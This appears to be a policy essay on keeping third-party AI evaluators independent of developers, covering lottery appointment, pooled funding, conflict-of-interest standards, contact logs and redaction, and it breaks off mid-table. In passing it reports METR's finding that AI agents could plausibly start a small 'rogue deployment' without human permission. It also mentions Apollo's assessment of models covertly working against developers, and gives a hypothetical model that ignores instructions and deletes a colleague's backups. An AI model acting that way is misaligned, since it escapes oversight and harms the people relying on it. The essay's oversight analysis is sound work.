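Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The heaviest polluters made most of the cuts.

None of the changes restricted what factories and auditors could say to each other. This suggests appointment and pay can matter a great deal even when contact is unrestricted. But the researchers introduced random assignment, central pay and repeat measurements together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. An AI scheme that copied only random assignment might have a much smaller effect.

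Gujarat also had many auditing firms that did much the same job, but in AI only a handful of evaluators could judge a model's biology skills. A lottery is still worth having with so few. Choosing freely among three auditors instead of five would still lower Marlow's expected result by about 4 points, and a lottery among the three would remove that advantage.

The lottery fails if Marlow can veto the winner, but developers have fair reasons to refuse some evaluators. In August, METR disclosed in its *Updates* that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An appointing body could check auditors' security and competence before the draw and admit only those who pass. Marlow could then object to an auditor on the list only by giving the appointing body a specific reason.

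### Who selects

Developers currently choose their own evaluators, a concern that experts raised in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The simplest alternative is to have a committee of the developer's independent directors appoint, pay and oversee them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires this arrangement for the firms that audit the accounts of US-listed companies. The White House accord already calls for an independent board committee, which could take on this role for AI evaluators. This would take the choice away from executives whose bonuses depend on a launch. But the directors still answer to shareholders who gain from the launch, so assigning evaluators through a lottery run by an outside body would be a stronger safeguard.

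A developer could also appoint several evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, published an open letter on this in September. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) proposes that developers appoint more than one evaluator and let them publish where their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company staff. In Marlow's case, two of the five auditors, chosen at random, would probably report different pass rates, and readers would see that the 50% line lies within the range of reasonable results. Marlow might pick the two most lenient if it made the choice itself.

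Credit-rating rules offer a way to let a company choose its evaluator while exposing that evaluator to competition. A bank that packages mortgages into bonds hires and pays the agency that rates them, so it has an interest in finding a generous one. The SEC's Rule 17g-5, as amended in 2009, gives rival agencies access to the evidence for such ratings. The hired agency keeps a protected website that lists the deals it is rating. The bank must promise in writing that it will post everything it gives the hired agency for the rating on its own protected site at the same time. Any other registered agency can then read the material and publish its own rating. The rival must certify that it will use the material only for ratings. If it opens ten or more deals in a year, it must also rate at least a tenth of them, which discourages agencies from reading the material without intending to rate the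 bonds.

The rule makes it harder to shop for a rating, since an agency that gives a generous one knows a competitor can check it. It also discourages private persuasion, because material meant to sway the hired agency must also go to its rivals. But rival agencies have published few ratings this way, because the work is expensive and nobody pays them for it.

A rating agency can redo a calculation from a list of mortgages in a shared folder, but a rival AI evaluator would need access to the same version of the model, the computing power to test it, and the logs and scoring guide from the first evaluation. It would also need money, a contractual right to publish and, for a biology test, security clearance. It would need some protection if it contradicts an evaluator that Marlow likes, because it may want Marlow to hire it next year. A workable rule for AI might open each evaluation to two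 or three vetted rivals and require that one of them, chosen at random, be paid to repeat part of it.

### Who pays

The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that "to a degree, the problem, as always, is money." Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that many evaluators are small, which puts them at risk of depending financially on the companies they assess.

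The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would bar any payment or reward that depends on the findings. It does not rule out a flat fee from the developer. A flat fee does not reward favorable findings directly, but the evaluator may still hope to be hired again the next year. The letter therefore also calls for funding mechanisms that give evaluators confidence that they will stay funded after unflattering findings, though it does not choose one. A separate condition covers evaluators' other business with developers, and Accenture appears to fail it.

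One option is to cap the share of an evaluator's income that can come from any one developer. Another part of Rule 17g-5 bars a rating agency from rating for a client that supplied 10% or more of its revenue in the previous financial year. If the same cap applied in AI, and an evaluator's only developer clients were the six companies in the White House accord, they could together supply less than 60% of its income. The rest would have to come from governments, charities or buyers of AI systems. The cap would therefore exclude most firms that depend on developers' fees, when there are already few evaluators.

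A pooled fund avoids that problem because developers pay the fund and the fund pays the evaluators, so no evaluator's income depends on one developer's approval. US law already uses a levy of this kind to fund oversight of company auditors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms, gets most of its money from a fee that listed companies pay according to their market value. A company can't withhold the fee in response to a strict inspection.

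A voluntary AI fund would lack that protection. If Marlow supplied $20 million of a $50 million fund, it could threaten to leave, which would put pressure on every evaluator the fund pays. Contributions should therefore be compulsory, or Marlow should pay several years in advance with no right to a refund. The fund would also need to fix each evaluation's budget before testing begins and keep developers' staff off the committee that awards the money. Even then, the committee would hold great power over a small field, and a developer might find it easier to court five committee members than thirty evaluators, so the contact rules would have to cover the committee as well.

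Paying auditors centrally was easier in Gujarat because pollution audits were similar to one another. AI evaluations vary more, and a four-month assessment inside OpenAI needs a very different budget from a week of biology tests. A fund could publish daily rates for each type of specialist and let the evaluator propose the number of days. A reviewer with no stake in the result would then approve the total.

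### METR's donors and free tokens

METR relies mainly on donations instead of payment from AI companies, and it also has a small contract from the European AI Office. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute. METR refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

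That last rule is stricter than METR's earlier position. Barnes wrote in an undated post in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual lab employees, except senior decision-makers, and would keep such gifts below half of its funding.

METR accepts "significant free tokens" from developers. Tokens are the small pieces of text that companies count to measure and charge for the use of their models. Some free use is unavoidable, because a developer can't reasonably charge an auditor for auditing the developer's own product. But METR also uses free tokens for research and engineering, and a developer could stop supplying those without refusing any evaluation. Readers can't judge the size of this dependence without a figure, so evaluators could publish the list-price value of their free tokens each year. They could also pay for the tokens they use outside evaluations.

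In September, a post about METR's donors by the writer Kevin Bass caused a public controversy and drew nearly 5 million views. He alleged that Anthropic shares owned by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help to fund two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, and that these organisations support METR. Protos reported the allegations in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* without checking them.

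Parts of the chain have support. Moskovitz replied that the Anthropic shares are "entirely in our foundation" and bring him no personal benefit. Forbes had earlier reported that he and his wife moved a stake into a nonprofit vehicle, and later put the stake at up to 0.8% of the company. But Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares did not literally go to his organisation. Good Ventures' latest tax filing doesn't name Anthropic, though it groups private holdings together without naming them. METR's list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, but the list is incomplete. It ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds without naming their donors. Protos gives no evidence for the allegation that METR slanted its reviews.

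Moskovitz's answer also leaves open whether the value of a stake in Anthropic could influence the foundation. At Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion, a 0.8% stake would be worth about $7.7 billion. If a damning report cut the valuation by 1%, the foundation would lose about $77 million, more than the total commitments METR raised in those six months. A donor can care about such a loss for purely charitable reasons, because the money would have paid for other grants.

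A more direct tie appears in METR's own list, which includes grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund has mainly distributed money from Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021. This tie also doesn't show that anyone influenced METR's work. METR can reduce the risk by having many donors, securing multi-year commitments and not telling staff what each donor has invested in. However, it cannot easily find large donors who are interested in AI but have never invested in it.

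In its conflict policy, METR tells staff to imagine that it had published every potential conflict in full, and to ask whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust" in the assessment. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman applies the same test to the whole field and thinks it fails. He traces how billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, how the charities fund evaluators, and how staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how the public would react if oil companies and the groups that monitor them had similar ties.

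His comparison shows why the public might distrust the evaluators, but he does not try to show that any particular verdict was wrong. His map also shows very different ties together. A grant from a charity whose founder owns shares is a weaker means of influence than a contract the developer can cancel. The test in METR's policy would be more convincing if someone outside METR applied it, knowing what the ties are.

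### AEF-1 and the ties that disqualify

The forum published AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), its standard on independence, on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce, which founded and chairs the forum, was among the first to adopt the standard, along with METR and SecureBio.

Section 2.2 of AEF-1 requires that "the system provider" (the developer under assessment) "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires only that the evaluator clearly disclose any potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation, and a checklist covers particular kinds. Clause 2.4(3) covers equity, including a stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator. Clause 2.4(5) covers staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor while working on the evaluation.

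*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) is the most detailed criticism of the standard. Bak-Coleman imagines a brother and sister who start an AI company. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. Their father also invests in the company. While the brother is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, and he worries that a critical report would lose him both the job and his next invitation to evaluate. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific prompt in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of this.

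He is right about the prompts, as far as jobs are concerned. The question about simultaneous work leaves out evaluators who resigned from the developer last month or are about to join it. But the general duty in section 2.4 is wider than the checklist. The brother's job offer is plainly a potential conflict, and he would break the standard by hiding it. The weakness is that he must recognise the conflict unprompted, and a reader who sees only correct answers may assume that nothing is missing.

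Bak-Coleman's real cases are milder than his invented one. One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. The checklist entry for simultaneous employment was "No", which was a correct answer to a narrow question. METR did tell its readers about the talks in the disclosure section of its report, which is Bak-Coleman's source. The disclosure leaves open why METR kept the evaluator on the assessment. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at certain tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. This finding doesn't help settle whether the talks mattered, because it is awkward for a company whose chief executive is calling for a slowdown but attractive to investors, and Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public.

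Another METR researcher had left OpenAI before working on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist omits the earlier job. A third researcher had consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people's opinions, and OpenAI credits him as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. His case appears the most troubling of the three because he had worked on the product he then helped to evaluate. All three may have done impartial work, and Bak-Coleman doesn't claim to have found a distorted result.

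Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, shows why an evaluator's ties to a developer's competitors matter. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Section 2.2 forbids control only by the developer being assessed, so OpenAI could in principle control a firm that evaluates Anthropic, and Anthropic could control one that evaluates OpenAI. Clause 2.4(3) would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds it. Bak-Coleman points out that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire, so Goodfire could have been assessing a possible buyer while that buyer's rival held shares in it.

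Medicine has a more practical rule for ties to competitors. As Bak-Coleman explains, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology count an expert's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a rival to a treatment discussed in their guidelines. The expert can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations the tie affects. AI evaluators could adopt the same rule. A former Marlow engineer could explain to the audit team how the model stores its logs, while others score the answers and write the verdict. The team would keep most of the benefit of the engineer's knowledge, which addresses the common objection that the field is too small to exclude anyone with experience.

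The rule for equity should be stricter, because its owner gains or loses directly from the verdict. Nobody who scores or writes up an evaluation should hold shares or options in the developer or a direct competitor, and neither should their spouse or anyone else in their household. An evaluator whose sister holds shares, as in Bak-Coleman's story, should at least disclose them and usually move to another project. Diversified funds should be exempt, because most pension funds already hold Alphabet and Microsoft, and a ban on every indirect holding would disqualify nearly everyone who has a pension.

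Former employees who hold a developer's private shares often cannot sell them until the company allows it, so a promise to sell later does not remove their conflict of interest. They should take no part in evaluating that company or its competitors until they have sold.

### How long a tie should last

Time limits vary widely between fields. The journal PNAS asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months, a window that Bak-Coleman cites as normal practice. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, auditors of very large online platforms must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so in the 12 months after it.

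Under US rules for company auditors, a former employee of the client may not take part in an audit of any period in which they worked there, however long ago they left. If someone from the audit team takes a senior financial post at the client, the audit firm generally can't audit that client until a year has passed.

| Rules | Current ties | Past ties | Later ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | No control by the developer; disclosure of equity, simultaneous jobs and other relevant conflicts | No checklist question about recent jobs | No checklist question about job offers |
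| PNAS | Disclosure | Disclosure for 48 months | None stated |
| Digital Services Act | No conflicts of interest; no fee that depends on the result | No related services for 12 months | No related services for 12 months |
| US company audits | No direct shareholding; no fee that depends on the result | No audit of a period in which the auditor worked for the client | One-year wait if an auditor takes a senior financial post at the client |

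In AI, permanently barring people from evaluating models they helped to build is a minor restriction, because developers replace their models within months. Such a bar would have kept the former OpenAI consultant off the GPT-4o evaluation. People who did other work at the same company could be recused from scoring for one or two years, then be required to disclose that work up to the four-year mark. This would let most experienced people return to full work fairly soon.

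An evaluator who discusses a job with the developer should report the talks and leave the assessment the same day, and the developer should record every approach to a member of the evaluation team. If only the evaluator has to report, disclosure depends on the person with the most to lose from it. Barring evaluators from joining the developer for 12 months after the evaluation would remove much of the temptation to please it in the hope of a job, but evaluators earn far less than developers' staff and may refuse the restriction without compensation.

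Appointments also need time limits. Embedded assessments are short, and the developer can decide whether to continue when one ends. METR's September agreement with Anthropic was for eight weeks. SecureBio, which has the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's own risk report. Anthropic told Reuters that it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review. SecureBio therefore knows during the review that the company will then decide how much it may see and publish next time, although Anthropic may decide purely on competence. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, a forum essay, describes evaluators as "subordinate" and dependent on access to the developers' systems.

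A fixed term removes much of this influence. If Marlow has to accept the same auditor for two years, for every model it releases in that time, and cannot reappoint it afterwards, the $800,000 of expected repeat profit no longer depends on pleasing Marlow. Marlow could end the term early only by proving a serious breach, such as a leak, to the body that made the appointment. But long terms increase the risk of cultural capture. The Digital Services Act limits a platform to ten consecutive years with one audit organisation. AI companies change much faster, so a shorter limit may suit them. The evaluator could also rotate individual staff every six months.

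### What the law requires

Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its signatories agree to have both their own staff and independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risk. These external evaluators must have relevant expertise and adequate information security.

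The Code lets a developer do without outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed, or if the developer searched early and found nobody suitable. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. Under the second exception, a very strict definition of independence may leave the developer with no outside evaluator at all, because nobody in a small field meets it. Regulators could avoid this by ranking ties, so that a developer must accept an evaluator with a minor, disclosed tie rather than claim that nobody is available. The AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, has held a workshop on what qualifications and independence to require, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

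The Digital Services Act is more exact. Besides its 12-month limits, it bars auditors who have conflicts of interest and prohibits fees that depend on the result. But the platform still chooses and pays its auditor, as the Gujarat factories did under the system in which auditors missed most of the violations.

### Who checks the evaluators

Evaluators fill in the AEF-1 checklist themselves, and the forum that wrote it consists of evaluators. NPR noted that the forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is also head of governance at Transluce, one of OpenAI's assessors. Professions often begin by regulating themselves. US accounting firms reviewed one another until the Enron scandal, after which Congress gave the job to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which now inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years.

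Better reports would let outsiders do some of the checking. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 28 earlier works about AI evaluations, proposes publishing a standard set of background facts with each evaluation. These include who the auditors are, what resources and access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. If a card for Marlow 5 stated that Marlow chose the auditor from five candidates, readers would have reason to suspect the 6-point shift even if they couldn't measure it.

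Repeat measurements worked as a check in Gujarat, where an engineer could measure the same chimney with an agreed instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit. AI evaluations have no such instrument. Anka Reuel, who studies them at Stanford, told NPR that broader tests, such as those of several AI agents working together, introduce more sources of variation. Two honest teams can get different results, so a difference between their results is weak evidence that either was dishonest.

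Repeating a fifth of the work would also be too weak a check. Suppose the auditor reports that Marlow 5 passed 46 of 100 tasks when the correct score was 52. If a second team runs 20 of the tasks again, its pass rate will have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, nearly twice the 6-point gap. Rescoring the answers the auditor stored works better because it removes the model's random variation. A second team that rescored all 100 answers might find six passes that the auditor had marked as failures, and no other errors. If scoring errors were equally likely to raise or lower the score, all six would lower it only once in 64 times (0.5⁶).

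That pattern would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove that Marlow caused it, since the auditor may have read the scoring guide too strictly. The method also checks only the scoring. Specialists would have to review separately whether the auditor chose easy tasks or gave the model poor instructions, and the auditor would have to keep every prompt and answer for them. The pooled fund should appoint and pay the second team, because a team hoping for Marlow's next contract has the same reason to be lenient as the first.

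## Managing contact from the first call to the published report

Even if a lottery picks Marlow's auditor and a pooled fund pays it, the auditor has to deal with Marlow almost daily for six weeks. Before the auditor has found anything, the two sides should agree on how they will communicate and what Marlow may do to the report, because any dispute about these rules after a finding is also a dispute about the finding.

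### The written terms

Developers' ordinary contracts are a poor starting point. Some can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express. Almost everything an evaluator learns inside a developer is confidential, so such a clause lets the company veto most of the report. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement and told readers that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required "review and approval" of its post.

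Developers do change these terms under pressure. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published, although both had promised evaluators editorial freedom in September. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Ten days later, Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's findings. The public promises probably gave the evaluators more bargaining power.

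The contract for Marlow 5 should fix the model version, the test dates and the publication date, and list what Marlow may withhold. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", and an AI company could describe almost anything as intellectual property. Marlow's contract could instead name the protected items, such as customer data and messages to its lawyers, and require Marlow to record any other refusal to share information. The contract also needs terms for draft review, redaction, withdrawal and employees who want to speak to the auditor.

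The contact log should begin with the first call, before any contract exists. Marlow can ask for easier questions while negotiating the fee, and a log started on the first day of testing would miss that request.

### The channel and the log

Each side names two people who may discuss the evaluation with the other. Marlow should not name sales or press staff, or anyone who decides on future contracts. If the auditor's team is large enough, its two contacts should not write the verdict, so that they can pass bug reports to the people who do without passing on an engineer's irritation.

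METR restricts information in a similar way to protect developers' secrets. Only the researchers who work on an unreleased model know which company made it, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even among themselves. This secrecy also helps because a developer's friend elsewhere in METR would not know which colleagues to lobby. METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses and reviews what went wrong. The contact log needs a similar page for calls that people forgot to record.

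All written messages go through one shared mailbox, which keeps an original copy of each message and is open to an overseer. The overseer should be someone neither side can dismiss, such as an employee of the body that ran the lottery. After any conversation, someone from the auditor's side writes a note the same day, with enough detail for a specialist who wasn't there to check the arguments. Marlow can add a correction to the note but cannot edit it.

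The sender labels each message as logistics, factual correction or merits. A factual correction also bears on the verdict, but it has its own label because the auditor can check it against the evidence. If the two sides disagree about a label, the stricter one applies. Part of the log for Marlow 5 might look like this:

| Date | Person and channel | Content | Label | Auditor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
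| 8 April | Marlow engineer, mailbox | New password for the test account | Logistics | None needed |
| 12 April | Marlow engineer, mailbox | Six tasks that the model passed contain their own answers | Factual correction | Removed the six tasks; asked for known faults in the tasks the model failed |
| 14 April | Marlow engineer, mailbox | Setup guide, which advises stopping the model after 20 minutes on each task | Sent as logistics; auditor changed it to merits | Ran the tasks with limits of 20 minutes and two hours |
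| 22 April | Marlow's head of safety, phone | "Will it be ready before our launch on 14 May?" | Merits, outside the channel | Ended the call; told the overseer the same day |
| 4 May | Marlow manager, mailbox | The word "substantial" overstates the results of two tasks | Merits | Reread both tasks; kept the word |

The setup guide is the borderline entry. Evaluators need such guides, and METR lists one among the materials OpenAI gave it for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of Marlow's guide explains how to install software, which is logistics. But suppose Marlow 5 passes 45% of the tasks in 20 minutes and 55% in two hours. The time limit then determines whether the model falls above or below the 50% line. The auditor should label the guide's advice about the time limit as merits because following it could change the score, even if the engineer copied it from a page for ordinary customers without thinking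 about the audit. It is better to report both results than to argue about which limit is fair.

Advice that a developer publishes is less of a problem. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design evaluations, and anyone can read and criticise them. An auditor who follows the recommendations only needs to cite them. If OpenAI sent the same advice privately to a team testing one of its models, the team should log it as contact on the merits.

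The auditor publishes a summary of the log with the report. The summary might show that Marlow sent 64 messages (51 about logistics, nine corrections and four arguments about the merits) and that one call took place outside the channel. It should also list every change the auditor made to the tests or the text after hearing from Marlow. This list is more useful than the totals because one message about a time limit can matter more than fifty about passwords.

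### Conversations that need a chaperone

Some disagreements are hard to settle by email, and US finance has a model for letting two people talk when one has a reason to pressure the other. In the late 1990s, research analysts at investment banks, who advise investors on which shares to buy, praised companies whose business the banks' dealmakers wanted. Under a 2003 settlement with the SEC and other authorities, dealmakers at ten large banks could ask analysts about the merits of a proposed deal only through the research department's managers or with legal or compliance staff present. The SEC and the banks later asked the court to relax this requirement, and in 2010 the judge refused.

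A chaperone needs to be present when someone who gains from the verdict of an AI evaluation speaks to someone who decides it. At Marlow that would cover a call about the 50% line, a meeting about the draft, and any conversation between the lead auditor and an executive during testing. An engineer can explain how Marlow stores its logs without a chaperone, and an employee with bad news about Marlow must be able to speak without one.

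The banks employed their own chaperones, but the SEC could inspect the banks and punish them. A voluntary AI scheme has no such regulator, so the chaperone should work for the overseer. Chaperones need to notice when a conversation leaves its agenda, stop it and write the note, none of which requires any knowledge of biology. Chaperoning four or five such meetings in six weeks would cost little.

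According to one of Reuters' sources, AI companies have discussed having their own employees watch embedded evaluators at work to stop trade secrets from leaking. These observers would hear the evaluators' questions and could tell managers where the investigation was heading. Other employees would also be less candid in front of a colleague. Controls on copying files would protect many of the same secrets without an observer in the room.

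### Draft review and silent withdrawal

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the best-documented case of an evaluator negotiating these terms with several developers at once. METR studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved the non-public information it could disclose, METR wrote the public report and released it in May. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make one highly robust against efforts to stop it.

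None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report, so METR could publish a conclusion that all of them disliked. Its earlier agreements had not always allowed this. But the companies had other powers, which METR described in a long footnote.

Until it approved the first piece of its non-public information for publication, each company could leave without METR telling anyone. This lets a developer see how the assessment is going before deciding whether to take part publicly. Suppose ten developers join such a scheme, the evaluator finds a serious problem at three, and two of those three leave. The report then covers eight companies, one of which has a serious problem, so the rate is 12.5% instead of 30%. Readers cannot correct the figure because they don't know that ten companies joined. The right to leave also puts pressure on the evaluator even if nobody uses it, because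 a company may withdraw entirely if the evaluator objects to a redaction.

Marlow could keep the right to withdraw, but the auditor would publish the date it left and the stage the work had reached, without guessing at the reason. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, describes why it is hard to go further and mark a company down for secrecy. If evaluators use their best guess about whatever a developer hides, a developer with unusually bad practices gains by hiding them. If they assume the worst, the company can dismiss them as ignorant. The site AI Lab Watch once rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff found the ratings less credible as a result. A bare notice of withdrawal avoids both problems, though it may discourage some companies from joining. METR had no precedent when it recruited four rival companies,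 so allowing silent withdrawal was probably a reasonable concession for a pilot, but it would be harder to justify in a second round.

METR also sent the companies a non-final draft one week before publication. An early draft lets a developer correct mistakes, but also gives it a week to prepare its public response and argue for changes. METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information from the companies. Information supplied this way can be selective, as Marlow's bug report was.

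Financial research has stricter rules for draft review. Rule 2241 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokerage firms, lets an analyst show a draft to the company it covers only so that the company can verify facts. The analyst may send sections of the draft but not the summary, the rating or the target price. If the analyst then wants to change the rating, legal or compliance staff must approve the change in writing. Marlow's auditor could give the overseer the complete draft, then send Marlow the methods and factual findings without the verdict. If the verdict changed after Marlow commented, the overseer could compare the two versions and ask why. Marlow would still need to see anything in the verdict that might help an attacker, and a security specialist outside its management could check those passages.

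### Claims the evaluator leaves out

METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships affected the pilot. It gave the silent exit and its "relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions as examples. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

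A careful editor would cut any claim that is both weak and irrelevant, but METR might have kept an equally weak claim that flattered a company. Nobody can check this from the published report. A contact log would not help, because an evaluator who wants to keep a relationship may drop a sentence without receiving any message about it. The auditor of Marlow 5 could record every claim it cuts after the first full draft, with the reason, and show the record to the overseer. The overseer could then see whether the auditor cut weak criticisms but kept weak compliments.

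Similar pressures affected the report by METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face break-in. The two groups said they edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, and that OpenAI's redaction of non-public information was the only other change that mattered to their conclusions. They also said their drafting choices reflected a worry that a harsh process would deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. This worry is reasonable, but emphasis and tone shape much of what readers take from a risk report. Changing "substantial" to "moderate" could pass as an edit to tone. A published list of such edits would let readers judge them. METR (2026) did something similar in March, when it published two versions of its review of an Anthropic risk report, with an appendix on how they differed.

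METR has published harsh verdicts despite its relationships with developers. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI's role in AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised Anthropic's survey of its own staff for its sample size and question framing. This is strong evidence that METR doesn't publish only what developers like, but it doesn't show what METR would have written with no relationship to protect.

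### Redaction

In the Frontier Risk Report, companies could remove or anonymise any of their non-public information. METR noted a redaction only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It said that several "interesting pieces of color" supporting its main claims had been removed without a note. This lets a developer keep a general finding but remove the incident that would make readers take it seriously. For example, a report could say that "Marlow 5 sometimes ignored instructions" but leave out that it deleted a colleague's backups.

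Redactions were much heavier in METR's November report on Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was free to disclose this and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

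The redactions left METR's conclusions in place, including its estimate of a twofold speed-up. METR also wrote that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would help other developers go faster and so increase the risks that worry METR.

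Both of his reasons are plausible, but they would justify hiding the evidence behind almost any finding about rapid progress, and Anthropic decided for itself how far they applied. The hidden evidence matters to readers because METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 times or 3 times, so a year at Anthropic might bring between 16 months' and three years' worth of progress at the old pace. A government deciding how urgently to act would want to know which end of that range the evidence supports.

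Shlegeris uses the term "evidence-laundering" for publishing a report whose conclusions depend on facts it does not state. He does not mean it as a criticism, because the method can inform the public without exposing trade secrets. It works only if readers trust the evaluator, and a second reviewer with full access would give them more reason to do so. METR has played a similar role. Anthropic gave it the unredacted version of a risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) judged the redactions against four criteria, including their scope.

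For Marlow 5, the contract should list the categories of information that Marlow may redact. Marlow would name a category for each redaction, the report would mark where it occurs, and a reader appointed by the overseer would check that it fits the category. Marlow could remove details from a finding but not the finding itself. If a redaction weakens the public evidence for a conclusion, the auditor should explain this both next to the conclusion and in an appendix.

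### Anthropic's tiers and OpenAI's first assessments

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out the company's reasons for giving outsiders access. Anthropic wants to account publicly for its decisions, but some of the relevant information would help attackers or competitors, so it shows that information to evaluators, who publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Reuters described the company's three tiers of access. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators see more and need no approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge publicly. METR's six embedded staff are in the third tier, with employee-like access and publication rights similar to those of the second tier.

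Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators while the two sides establish a working relationship. A new evaluator might well reveal a secret by accident, but the right to approve the whole report also lets Anthropic block criticism. Narrow redactions would keep secrets out of the report without giving Anthropic that power.

The third tier limits redaction to narrow categories, whereas Anthropic could redact anything non-public from METR's November report. McCandlish described that report as separate from the embedded scheme, so its heavy redactions don't show how the new terms will work. The difference may still turn out to be small, because the protected categories include details of a model's architecture, which may cover some evidence about why models are improving faster. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports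 that when there is a strong reason, Anthropic will generally try to share such details with METR after an internal check.

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change its behaviour, whereas METR can only publish what it finds.

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments in November, with each assessor covering a different subject. Apollo will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It sets its own priorities within agreed limits, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage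 of OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour, and thezvi notes that Transluce cannot publicly disclose its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. ITPro reports that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them.

None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out. Anthropic listed that check among the purposes of embedded evaluation when it announced its partnership with Accenture.

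| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
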